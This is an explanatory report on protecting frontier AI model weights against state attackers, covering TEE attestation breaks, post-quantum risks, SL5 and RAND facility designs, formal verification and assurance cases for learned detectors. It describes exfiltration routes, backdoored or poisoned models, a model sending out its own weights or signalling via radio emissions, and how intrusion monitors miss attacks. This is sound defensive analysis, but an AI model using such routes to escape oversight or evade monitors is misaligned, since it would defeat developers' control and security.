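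This result is more damaging than a physical attack would be, because the design is specifically meant to stop attackers who control the host's software. It is also narrower, because Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on AMD's Milan chips. A developer with newer chips can have its key service refuse attestations from Milan. If an assurance case cited only "AMD attestation", readers could not tell which generation it relied on.

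### Reading secrets from the memory bus

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes a physical attack on newer servers, which the researchers disclosed in October 2025. They placed an interposer, a small device, between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Theirs cost less than $1,000 second-hand, and they needed only tweezers and a simple soldering iron to assemble it.

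According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the attack and Battering RAM, another physical attack from 2025, are both possible because the processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value while the key stays the same, so an observer can learn to recognise those values and work out secrets from the pattern without breaking the encryption itself. Chuang and colleagues call deterministic encryption a step back from Intel's older TEE for personal computers, which the company gave up to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

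Chuang and colleagues recovered the attestation key from an Intel server with the highest trust status. With it, they could sign a valid attestation for any software on any machine, even one without a TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running workloads on NVIDIA GPUs without TEE protection, by presenting an attestation from a different computer. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, despite a feature meant to hide even the encrypted data from the hypervisor.

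In its 2025 security announcement *TEE.fail*, Intel excludes such attacks from the protection it promises. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a mitigation. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update to existing processors cannot repair the memory encryption, so a real fix requires new hardware. Asad and colleagues argue that such attacks confirm the decision to leave physical access out of the threat model. That is fair to the chip makers, who never claimed to stop physical attacks. But a developer who uses their attestation as evidence has to exclude physical attacks too, and the hypothetical developer's attackers have a million dollars, a thousand times what the equipment costs, and can bribe an employee.

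RAND recommends TEEs for SL4 and SL5 provided that they include protection against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD both decline to promise. The dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners also centered on people with physical access to the servers. A TEE protects well against a cloud administrator who logs in remotely, but poorly against a technician who can open the server.

An attacker might not need to enter the developer's building. If the key service accepts an attestation from any genuine Intel chip, a thief can buy a server, extract its key at home and send the service a forged attestation. On the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure, a valid attestation then scores 0, because the service would receive the same document whether or not a TEE existed. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from specific processors known to be in secure places. The thief would then have to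 tamper with one of the developer's own hosts.

Suppose that cluster A has 500 serving hosts. One compromised host is enough, since each of them receives the key to the whole model. To keep the total risk from tampering below the 0.17% a year that the earlier calculation allowed for one attack vector, the average risk per host must be below

0.0017 ÷ 500 = 0.0000034

or about one in 300,000. No trial of locks and cameras could demonstrate a rate that low, so the developer again needs an argument from design. Fitting an interposer means removing a memory module, which means shutting the host down. The key service could refuse any host that has lost power until two people have inspected it. That rule would not stop an attacker who tampers with a server before delivery, but it would turn an undetectable attack into one that has to get past an inspection.

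### Gaps in the accelerators

CPUs have had trusted execution environments (TEEs) for longer than accelerators have, but model weights are in the accelerators most of the time. Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips fall short of their draft SL5 standard in several ways.

NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on the host processor's TEE to isolate their memory and verify their code. A failure in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore expose weights on an NVIDIA chip. The draft calls for accelerators that hold their own keys, prove their own identity and can block the host from accessing their memory. Commercial threat models for accelerators also exclude physical attacks, while the draft calls for tamper protection around the cores and memory where data is unencrypted.

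When a model is too large for one accelerator, the data travelling between accelerators also needs protection. The developer's 1-terabyte model needs more than five accelerators with 200 gigabytes of memory each. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and leave the security of these connections outside their design, while the SL5 draft requires encryption on them. A developer who combined the two documents without noticing this difference would leave the connections unprotected, even if each chip was properly protected.

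A subtler attack combines permitted operations to leak data. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of numbers from one area of memory to another, and a second sends the contents of an output area to the user. Both are necessary and carry valid signatures. An attacker who can choose their order and inputs can use the first to copy weights into the output area and the second to send them out. Checking signatures would not detect this, because the approval covers each operation but not the sequence.

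Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, leaves the host processor out of the trusted computing base and has the accelerator's firmware attest to both the tasks and their order. Alternatively, the developer can merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or together. This needs no help from chip makers but complicates the software. New hardware features take years to develop, so a company that wants them by 2028 or 2029, the target of the task force behind the draft, has to negotiate with its suppliers now.

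### When a cryptographic assumption expires

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of military and intelligence systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA called discoveries by AI companies, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". A joint statement from the NSA and two other government bodies was calmer and described no "immediate and widespread threat" from recent advances in AI.

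OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that each had discovered, during tests of unreleased models, that some widely used internet cryptography is weaker than people had believed. These weaknesses are mathematical and as old as the algorithms themselves. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. This suggests that the weaknesses are in today's public-key cryptography, which those standards replace. The NSA's approved list is consistent with this. According to UA.News' *National Security Agency outlines six steps for transition to post-quantum cryptography*, the list has new algorithms for signatures and key agreement but keeps AES-256 for encryption and SHA-384 for hashing.

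The list shows which parts of the attestation chain a developer should worry about.

| Part of the chain | Cryptography | Status on the NSA's list |
|---|---|---|
| Checking firmware at start-up | Public-key signatures | Needs a new algorithm |
| Measuring the software | SHA-384 | Stays |
| Signing the attestation | ECDSA P-384 on AMD chips | Needs a new algorithm |
| Sending the weights' key and the user's request | Public-key encryption or key exchange | Needs a new algorithm |
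| Encrypting stored weights and memory | AES-256 (AES-128 for memory on Milan chips) | AES-256 stays |

An attacker who could forge the chip maker's signature could fake a TEE and request the weights' key from the key service, without an interposer or a stolen chip. Breaking the key exchange would let an attacker recover keys from old recordings. A thief could therefore copy the encrypted weights now, record the message in step 4 that carries their key, and decrypt the weights once the exchange can be broken. The developer's claim covers 12 months, so it could be true even if the thief copied everything in that period and decrypted the weights a year later. To close this loophole, the developer should count a stolen copy of the encrypted weights as a loss if an outsider could have recorded the matching key exchange.

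Some of the repair is ordinary software work, and OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their own post-quantum migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Chips are harder to change. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime, and that buying equipment without post-quantum protection could lead to costly replacement. A developer ordering servers today should ask which signature algorithms are permanently built into the chips.

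Until the migration is complete, confidence that nobody can exploit the new weaknesses rests partly on OpenAI and Anthropic keeping the details secret. An SL4 case that relies on the old algorithms therefore assumes that a leading state has neither found the weaknesses itself nor stolen the details from these companies, whose security reportedly falls short of SL4.

The replacements will also need monitoring. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Experts judged that it fell far short of breaking either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, which also did not affect systems in use. None of this makes AES-256 a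 bad choice, but the case should treat "the cryptography is secure" as a dated assumption about named algorithms and list the events that would reopen it.

### Which program and which weights

Even with every link intact, attestation identifies software without showing that it is secure. Asad and colleagues describe this as "identity, not behavior", since a backdoored program still produces a correct measurement. The measurement also describes the program only as it started, so it stays the same if an attacker exploits a bug with a malicious request an hour later.

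The generic loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend leaves a further gap in the argument for the developer's second top claim, that nobody has altered the model. The weights are not part of the measured image, so two hosts with identical measurements could be running different models. The developer can fix this by having the loader hash the weights, compare the result with a value the developer has signed, and stop if they differ. An outsider who could read the loader's code would then know which weights were running.

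That outsider would still not know how the model will answer an untested request. The loader can verify that all 500 billion weights are the ones the developer approved, but no reviewer can read those weights the way they can read the loader's code. If somebody planted a backdoor before the developer signed the weights, the hash would still match on all 500 hosts.

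## Facilities designed to withstand nation-states

Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their attestation guarantees, so a developer who expects a state to physically open its servers has to rely on the building that houses them. Two proposals from 2026 describe such buildings. Under the draft SL5 standard, an AI company would continue most of its current activities with much stricter controls. RAND's secure inference data center would drop most of those activities so that there is less to defend.

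### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has about 100 people on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers. It wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and ordering chips.

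The draft is an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53. It keeps the wording of NIST's controls, fills in the values that NIST leaves open and adds guidance, so an auditor who knows the catalogue can quickly see what is new. The Foundation for American Innovation recommended the same approach in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) after finding that the common standards were not designed for AI training and, for example, include too little about protecting checkpoints. NIST has begun its own voluntary guidance with a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026).

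These facilities are designed to withstand attackers in RAND's OC5 category, who have about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues add that these attackers have expertise years ahead of anything public and work for a state that has spent decades gaining access to other people's systems. The typical defender is a company that is close to automating its own AI research and whose best model is worth more for internal use than as a product.

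That company would do all its work with its most sensitive models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. This network contains the Weight Enclaves, with their capped outbound links. Training, inference and any research that needs the weights take place in an enclave, where only tested and cryptographically signed code can run, so researchers cannot type in new code and try it there. Experiments that AI models write and run on their own must stay in confined environments outside the enclaves.

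The rooms follow US government rules for places that hold intelligence secrets. They have no windows if safety codes allow, entrances have two interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Shielded racks reduce radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, because an eavesdropper can learn secrets from them and a model might use them to send messages.

Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Operations on weights also need two people's approval.

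The number of people at the highest level matters as much as a two-person rule. Suppose that a hostile state has a 1% chance each year of recruiting any given person at that level, independently of the others. If there are 30 such people, the chance that it recruits at least one is 26%, and the chance that it recruits at least two is 3.6%. That is still about 20 times the 0.17% that the earlier calculation allowed for one attack vector. With only six people, the chance of recruiting at least two falls to 0.15%, which meets the target. But keeping two people on site around the clock takes at least nine people working 40 hours a week, and with nine the chance is 0.34%, twice that allowance. A recruit might also help the state find a second one, in which case the recruitments would not be independent.

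### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. In place of a government clearance, they propose a disclosure form modelled on the government's, checked against sources that companies can lawfully use, with interviews for the two highest levels. Laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring that follows. Their draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, though they ask whether such a certificate means much compared with a government's. It would be weak evidence in an assurance case, because the person making the claim also accepts it.

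Hostile data is another open problem. All outside data must stay in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people review what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that even the best available detection is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Attackers also need little material. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a model stayed nearly constant regardless of the training set's size. A developer could therefore show that every document was screened without showing that the screening would have caught a poisoned one.

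The third question concerns links between sites. The "air-gapped" network may span several cities and encrypt the traffic between them, so its isolation depends partly on cryptography. Every link needs at least two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The draft counts suppliers as different if the devices are produced by different companies. Those companies can still buy the same chip or use the same software library, which would be an undercutting defeater for the claim that the layers fail independently. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether several encryptors in a row would stop a state.

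### Starting from the losses

RAND's design comes from a different method of analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, developed with colleagues at MIT. STPA assumes that accidents often happen when every component works as designed but the system as a whole lacks a necessary constraint. William Young later worked with Leveson to apply it to security.

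An STPA analyst first lists the losses that the owner cannot accept, then the system states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the control structure, showing which people and machines instruct which others and what feedback they receive. For each instruction, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen and what constraint would prevent it.

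The hypothetical developer could apply this to the repair of a faulty serving host. The loss is a readable copy of the weights outside the cluster, and the relevant instruction is "erase this host and release it". Harm follows if nobody orders the erasure, if a technician releases the host before the erasure has finished, or if the erasure covers only the registered drives. The third case points to the forgotten host drives. An analyst who assumes that the erasure covers everything could still miss them, but the method at least makes the analyst examine the point at which the hardware leaves.

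In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) describe using STPA on an AI data center facing a state attacker. Working from a generic architecture, they listed the steps in the data center's work, removed every step and feature they could, defined how each remaining controller must behave, and then repeated the process. They contrast this with the usual practice of starting from threats and adding technical controls. Their slides give five design decisions, and the last column here lists what each one makes unnecessary or rare.

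| Topic | Decision | What it removes or reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Tolerates delays and interruptions | Urgent repairs, permanent connections |
| Software and connectivity | Fixed software, no networking | Updates, remote administration |
| Design | Custom and special-purpose | Unused features of general products |
| Materials | Restricted physical inputs | Chances to bring in altered parts |
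| People | Few on site | Insiders and visitors |

The resulting argument makes completeness less of a problem than it is for RAND's list of 38 attack vectors. It requires a complete list of the ways data and objects can leave the building, which the building's designers chose themselves. This list is finite and gets shorter each time the designers remove some of those ways. It can still be wrong, as the asset register was, but an inspector can check it against the building.

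Comer and Young conclude that taking a general-purpose data center and adding controls "has limited upside". The remark applies to any overlay on NIST's catalogue, including the SL5 draft. Their evidence is their experience on one project and feedback from its participants. They report that alignment on strategy let executives settle questions in two days instead of two months. They also report that only subject experts could refine the design accurately, and that departing from the standard STPA process required a facilitator. Nobody has compared the two approaches by attacking a data center built each way.

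In August 2026, RAND published the full design of a secure inference data center, a purpose-built SL5 facility for running trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction. A simple diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, with no return fibre.

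A data diode supports a very strong claim that data cannot flow backward through it, whatever software an intruder installs, but no claim about the data it lets through. If customers' requests come in through a diode, the answers have to leave by another path, and an intruder can hide model weights in them. The developer would still need to cap how much data leaves by that path. The diode does remove the ordinary two-way connection that an intruder uses to explore a network and adapt an attack to what they find.

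RAND said in 2026 that proven technologies are enough to build its inference sites. This can be true even though it judged SL5 unattainable in 2024, because a site that only runs a fixed model is much easier to defend than a whole AI company. But the 2026 claim is about the technologies. RAND also recommends that others begin detailed design and prototyping, so there is no record yet of a complete site withstanding a skilled attacker.

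### What a proof covers

RAND recommends formal verification for the most critical components, including the protocols that pass data between the separated parts. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. People or AI systems write the proof, and a small program checks each step. Testing cannot cover every input, since even a component that reads just two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs.

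A proof is attractive in a security case mainly because it does not depend on a list of attacks. *subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues that a proof can block methods of subversion that nobody has anticipated, provided that the specification requires the right thing. Suppose the developer proves that its outgoing gateway never passes a message longer than 4,096 bytes. The theorem holds against every attacker who can only send inputs to the gateway, but a thief could still take the 250-gigabyte copy in 61 million permitted messages, so the specification should also have limited the total amount of data sent.

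DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a small drone with mathematically verified flight software, then hired expert teams to break into it. The teams failed, according to an opinion article in Defense One (2025) that calls the software "unbreakable". A limited number of attempts cannot justify that word, but the result does show that verified software can withstand both a reviewer's inspection and a real attack.

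AI has made such proofs much faster and cheaper to produce. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents helped verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 102 days. The proof has about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of code, or 240 for each line. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports verifying a widely used library in 11.4 hours for $467, where the original developers had needed three people for five months. In November 2026, Google DeepMind verified the core of the Signal messaging protocol in four weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* notes that the proof covers the compiled program, so a compiler bug could not undermine it.

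These projects also show what a proof leaves to trust:

- **The specification.** The Signal result depends on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that must be right, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. Human experts reviewed every specification, as ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports, and the system correctly proved two versions with old bugs put back in to be insecure.
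- **The model of the hardware.** The xv6 project found 11 bugs in the operating system, and also one in the formal description of the processor on which the proof relied.
- **Components taken as given.** The Signal proof assumes that the low-level cryptography does what its contracts state.
- **Effects outside the model.** The library proof shows that the code computes the right answers, but does not rule out leaking a key through how long it takes.

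An interposer on the memory bus falls under the last heading. A proof about software doesn't rule out someone reading data off the wires, so the developer still needs the guarded building.

The proofs also show why RAND removes features first. A serving system with 10 million lines of code is about 1,500 times the size of xv6, so verifying it at the same pace would take about 420 years. The real figure would be much lower, because more agents could share the work and the xv6 team spent part of its 102 days building its method. But people would also have to write and review the specifications, and the effort this takes has not fallen as quickly. Verifying a gateway with a few thousand lines is realistic today.

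RAND has funded two efforts to test what formal methods can do. The first, a June 2026 study, examined whether they could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes that study in one sentence. Galois' *High Voltage* describes the second effort, in which the verification company Galois and the AI company Math, Inc. set out to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code with AI help. The code implements the WireGuard handshake, in which two computers agree on keys for an encrypted connection. Galois uses an established set of tools and Math, Inc. uses a newer one. They promise either a machine-checked proof that the code follows the protocol and handles memory safely, or a detailed account of what prevented one. Galois has not published an outcome.

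A proof that WireGuard's handshake code is correct would be useful for the links between SL5 sites, which can be built with WireGuard, because attackers could not then exploit programming errors in the handshake. It would not settle the open question in the SL5 draft, because a state might still attack the encryptor's hardware or the public-key cryptography that WireGuard also uses.

### Training, serving and the public

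The two designs support different claims and cost their users different things.

| | SL5 draft | Secure inference data center |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Training, internal use, automated research | Serving only |
| Easiest to show | Theft over the network would take too long | Few ways out exist, and critical components meet their specifications |
| Hardest to show | Staff are loyal and outside data is clean | The model and the parts were sound on arrival |
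| Main cost | Slower research, obstacles to training across sites | Delays for users, difficult updates |

The SL5 draft would mostly slow down researchers who work directly with weights. If testing and signing a change took four hours, a researcher who studies the inside of a model and now tries ten small changes a day could try only two in sequence. Researchers who only need a model's answers would be slowed less, because they can work outside the enclave. The SL5 draft accepts such delays for a company whose models do much of the research, but competitors without these rules would move faster, so the Task Force wants companies to prepare for SL5 without switching yet.

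The fixed software in RAND's design protects against malicious updates but also delays good ones. At an isolated site with few staff, fixing a bug in the serving program, replacing an old signature algorithm or installing a better model could each require a physical delivery and another round of checks. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response seems an odd fit for a design that allows service interruptions, unless the responders have another system to fall back on.

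Neither proposal would let the hypothetical developer offer its best model to the public. Thiergart and colleagues specify that the SL5 network has no publicly accessible components. If the developer also put the weights on an ordinary serving cluster, a thief could steal them from there without attacking the enclave. RAND's site can answer questions from outside, but only for users who accept its limits, and it does not protect the cluster where the model was trained. A developer could combine the two designs by training in an enclave, carrying the encrypted weights on a drive to an inference site, and selling the public a weaker model. Its assurance case would then need a separate claim that the weights are secure in transit, which neither design fully provides.

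### Sabotage and foreign-made parts

An attacker who cannot steal a model may instead try to stop its owner from using it. In April 2025, TIME reported on a study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. They had visited a large company's data center with former special forces personnel, and they described an attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. They had also heard of a real attack on an unnamed component that would have closed a similar site for months if it had succeeded.

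The public version of the study omits how the $20,000 attack works, what it targets and what would prevent it. There are good reasons for this, but outsiders therefore cannot check the figure or tell whether a particular site is exposed. OpenAI called the study's separate claims about OpenAI's security outdated. The $20,000 figure is best treated as a warning for developers to investigate, not as evidence about their own sites.

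Publicly reported events support the general concern. On 1 March 2026, Iran attacked two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security. Services failed across the region. Large sites are also hard to hide. One that Anthropic uses in Indiana draws an estimated 751 megawatts. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) ranks power disruption, physical attack and cyberattack as the most acute threats. It asks for $2 billion in extra cyber and physical defences by 2030, compared with at least $500 billion for computing itself.

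The two facility designs do little to protect availability. Thiergart and colleagues include it among their goals, but most of their detailed controls are against theft and tampering, and which building rules apply depends on whether a company is worried about sabotage. In its summary, RAND promises confidentiality and integrity but doesn't mention availability. Some protections against theft also make sabotage easier. Confining an enclave to one building gives attackers a single target, and if an encryptor shuts the link when it fails, an attacker can cut the link by breaking the encryptor.

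A foreign supplier could hide something in a part or refuse to deliver a replacement. According to Gladstone, many critical components come mostly or only from China, often with waiting lists of several years, and China would probably delay shipments if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) notes that US agencies are already banning some foreign-made data center equipment. A ban reduces the risk of compromised parts but can make replacements harder to get, because it leaves fewer places to buy them.

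To guard against hidden functions, the SL5 draft relies on approved suppliers, inspection with X-rays and electrical tests, and trials on a sample of accelerators before acceptance. Sampling works well for finding a fault that affects many parts, as in the developer's test of 200 drives, but it often misses tampering with only a few. If a state has tampered with 10 of 10,000 accelerators and the developer examines 500 at random, it has a 60% chance of missing all 10. Buying from several makers would help, but only a few companies make AI accelerators, which also leaves customers with little power to demand changes.

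Refused deliveries are easier to plan for. A $2 billion site that would otherwise run for four years loses about $42 million of its value in each idle month, or $250–500 million over the outage that Gladstone describes. That amount would buy many spare transformers and pumps. The developer can choose spares without the redacted pages by listing every component whose failure would stop the site and whose replacement would take more than a month. It can then switch off each one in a planned test to see whether the backup works.

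## Arguing about learned components that have no complete specification

Engineers can state in advance what a spare pump or a network gateway must do for every input or condition it may meet. This statement is the part's specification, and ordinary assurance depends on having one.

A developer might claim that no more than 40 gigabytes of weights will leave the cluster over the network within 12 months. The developer can divide this claim into requirements for separate parts. The limiter must never pass more than 1,270 bytes per second, the cabling must route every outbound connection through the limiter, and maintenance staff must repeat the exfiltration test whenever they move a cable. Different people can check each part against its own requirement, and if every part passes, the claim follows. Reviewers of the whole case don't need to know how the limiter works inside. *A Structured Approach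 to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in aerospace, rail and nuclear power, where the same input produces the same output and, once the system has passed its checks, the case changes little until the design does.

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training. Suppose the developer adds a model that reads the logs of its serving hosts and raises an alarm when it finds an intrusion. The requirement would be "raise an alarm whenever a log records an intrusion", but nobody can write a rule that decides, for every possible log, whether it records one. If the engineers could, they would program the rule instead of training a model. Training adjusts the model's weights until its answers match a few thousand labelled examples, but nobody has specified what it should do with logs that look different.

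Test results for learned components also carry over to new conditions less reliably than those for conventional parts. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gradually added haze to the test pictures of several image classifiers. The best classifier changed as the haze thickened, so accuracy on clear pictures was a poor guide to which one to use in haze. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover much of what a large model can do only after training it, and that a new prompt or some extra training can change its behaviour. Testers often have no correct answers to compare the model's outputs with, so they argue that the model is no worse than whatever it replaces, which may never have passed a formal assessment.

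People have no complete specification either, and security has always depended on guards, operators and code reviewers. A company vets them, limits what each can do alone and checks samples of their work. Much of this carries over to models, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake at the same time, and an attacker who obtains a similar model can practise attacks on it in private. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, dropped from a trial safety case the assumption that oversight which works for employees also works for AI agents. They had no evidence for it, and agents differ from people in speed and volume of output.

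### What the infrastructure asks of its models

Models now play several roles in the infrastructure that trains and serves them, and a security case needs something different from each.

| Role | What the case needs | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Asset that attackers want | Almost nothing about its behaviour, unless it runs as an agent | Hashes, caps and locks |
| Author of infrastructure code | Code that meets its specification | Tests, proofs, human readers |
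| Reviewer of that code | A correct verdict | Code with planted flaws, a second reviewer |
| Detector of intrusions or hostile data | An alarm on real attacks and few others | Staged attacks |

When the model is considered only as an asset to protect, it is a terabyte of data, and a cap on outbound traffic works the same way whatever that data encodes. The model's behaviour matters when it acts as an agent inside the cluster, because it might then send out its own weights.

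An assurance case can accommodate a model that writes code more easily than one that reviews it, because the code can have a specification even though the model has none. AI agents wrote the proof about the xv6 operating system described earlier, but a small program checked every step, so nobody had to trust the agents. A model that reviews code produces only an opinion, so if the developer cites "the model approved this change" as evidence, the model becomes part of the trusted computing base.

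Using one model to generate both the code and the guardrails around it makes this worse. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, a telecoms practitioner argues that the two should come from separate AI systems, for the same reason that developers should not test their own work.

### Trusting the parts around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want engineers to aim for the safe use of AI rather than "safe AI". Under this approach, which they call a dependability view, engineers should know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties they need. Since nobody knows this about a learned component, Bloomfield and Rushby treat it as an untrusted black box and put a check around it, so that the assurance claim rests on the check.

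Suppose that a model manages the cluster's network settings. The developer could build the check like this:

1. The model proposes new settings but has no power to apply them.
2. A short conventional program works out which connections the new settings would allow.
3. The program searches for any path from a host with weights to the outside that avoids the limiter.
4. It rejects the settings if it finds such a path and applies them otherwise.

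The engineers can specify the one property that the claim about theft needs, even though they still can't specify good network management. The case now depends on a program short enough to verify formally, and on whether that program's map matches the real cabling. An attacker who took over the model could still propose settings that made the cluster very slow, so a claim about availability would need a different check.

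The approach assumes that somebody can specify what is safe at the boundary of the learned part, and that the part can affect the rest of the system only through that boundary. Both assumptions are reasonable for network settings, but no short program can confirm that the log detector's model was right not to raise an alert. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this difficulty with general-purpose language models, whose users often judge results by "I know it when I see it". They argue that further training suppresses a model's errors only imperfectly, because it has a huge number of defects, each very rare. Such a system therefore needs an outside check, which will probably need AI too.

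Bloomfield and Rushby ask for AI checkers that differ from the systems they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. This is sound advice, but the checker has no complete specification either, so the developer must still argue for its reliability without one. The developer gains something only if checking is easier than doing the task. This is often true of code, where a reviewer can run tests, and less often true of logs. The advice doesn't depend on Bloomfield and Rushby's view that human-level AI is remote, although a more capable model would be harder to guard.

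### Two detectors that miss the same attacks

Suppose that the developer buys a second log detector, and that each detector misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss an attack 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the same attacks beat both, the pair misses 10%, and the second detector has added nothing. Between these extremes, the chance that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each detector and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, almost four times the figure that a hopeful author would get by multiplying.

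Detectors from two companies are likely to have correlated failures, because they may start from the same base model or learn from the same public collection of attacks. The paired encryptors in the draft SL5 standard have the same weakness. There is a similar gap in the trial safety case by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues. They claim that four properties are together enough to keep an AI agent safe, and note in their list of defeaters that this holds only if no single failure affects all four.

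The developer can measure the overlap by running both detectors on the same 1,000 staged attacks. Each should miss about 100. If about ten of those misses are shared, independence is plausible for attacks of that kind, while 40 shared misses would mean that the pair misses 4% of the attacks. The case should cite the measured figure.

Even a measured 1% is an average over the staged attacks, and an attacker who learns which methods beat both detectors will use those. A completely different kind of control helps more here than a third detector would. The cap on outbound data does not rely on logs, so it still limits how much data an intruder can send out when the intrusion leaves no trace in them.

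### A case for the learned part itself

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building an assurance case for a machine learning model. The top claim is that the model meets the safety requirements allocated to it in a defined environment. The case partly replaces the missing specification with measurable requirements for one use in one setting. Habli and colleagues include AMLAS in a larger argument that also covers the system around the model and the ethics of using it.

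AMLAS has six stages. The table applies them to the log detector using invented requirements, first for a purpose-built model and then for a general-purpose model instructed to read logs.

| Stage | Purpose-built detector | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | State what the detector does and on which hosts | The same |
| Requirements | Raise an alarm within ten minutes on 90% of intrusions, with at most 20 false alarms a day | The same |
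| Data management | Show that the training logs are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Nobody collected the training data for this use |
| Model learning | Show that choices in training follow from the requirements | Training ended before anyone set the requirements |
| Verification | Test on logs that played no part in training | Possible, though the model may have seen public test logs |
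| Deployment | Show that the detector still works on the live hosts | A supplier's update can change the model |

An example from medicine shows how the model learning stage can clearly link a hazard to a training decision. A model that recommended treatment for sepsis proposed a large, sudden change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, against 3% for clinicians. Such changes can harm patients. The researchers gave the model information about the change in dose and retrained it with a penalty for large changes. The figure fell to 8%, which was still more than twice the clinicians' rate.

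AMLAS assumes that engineers can describe the environment and collect data that represents it. One satellite system for spotting wildfires is required to identify 95% of the active fires it photographs. Engineers can check this because people on the ground learn about the fires it missed. But intruders try to stay hidden, and they change their methods when a detector starts to work. Data on intrusions can therefore be complete only for attacks that somebody has already caught.

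For general-purpose models, the table shows the difficulty in the middle two stages. Habli and colleagues say that developers rarely specify an intended context for such models, which conflicts with the tradition of treating safety as a property of a system in its context. Debate has shifted from context to capability. The York template for these models has a separate argument for each dangerous capability, either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues describe research on such arguments as early and without independent scrutiny.

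The developer can still use four of the six stages for a general-purpose log reader. But the developer can then say little about why the model behaves as it does, so the argument relies mostly on the tests.

### How many trials a small claim needs

Suppose that the log detector has judged n logs with known answers and got every one right. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate:

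p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A claim of at most one error in a million therefore needs about 3 million trials without an error. If one error turns up, it needs about 4.7 million.

The rule also shows that a short test without failures proves little. Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent caught all 37 attacks in one test set, but by this rule it could still miss 8% of attacks like those. An automotive engineer in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* works towards a much stricter target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or 34,000 years for one car.

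All of this assumes that the trials are a random sample of the inputs the detector will receive in use, which is false when an attacker chooses them. Suppose the detector would misclassify one log in 10 million. A test on 3 million random logs would have a 74% chance of finding none of these errors. The developer could then correctly report an error rate below one in a million, but an attacker who can produce such logs on purpose could make the detector fail every time.

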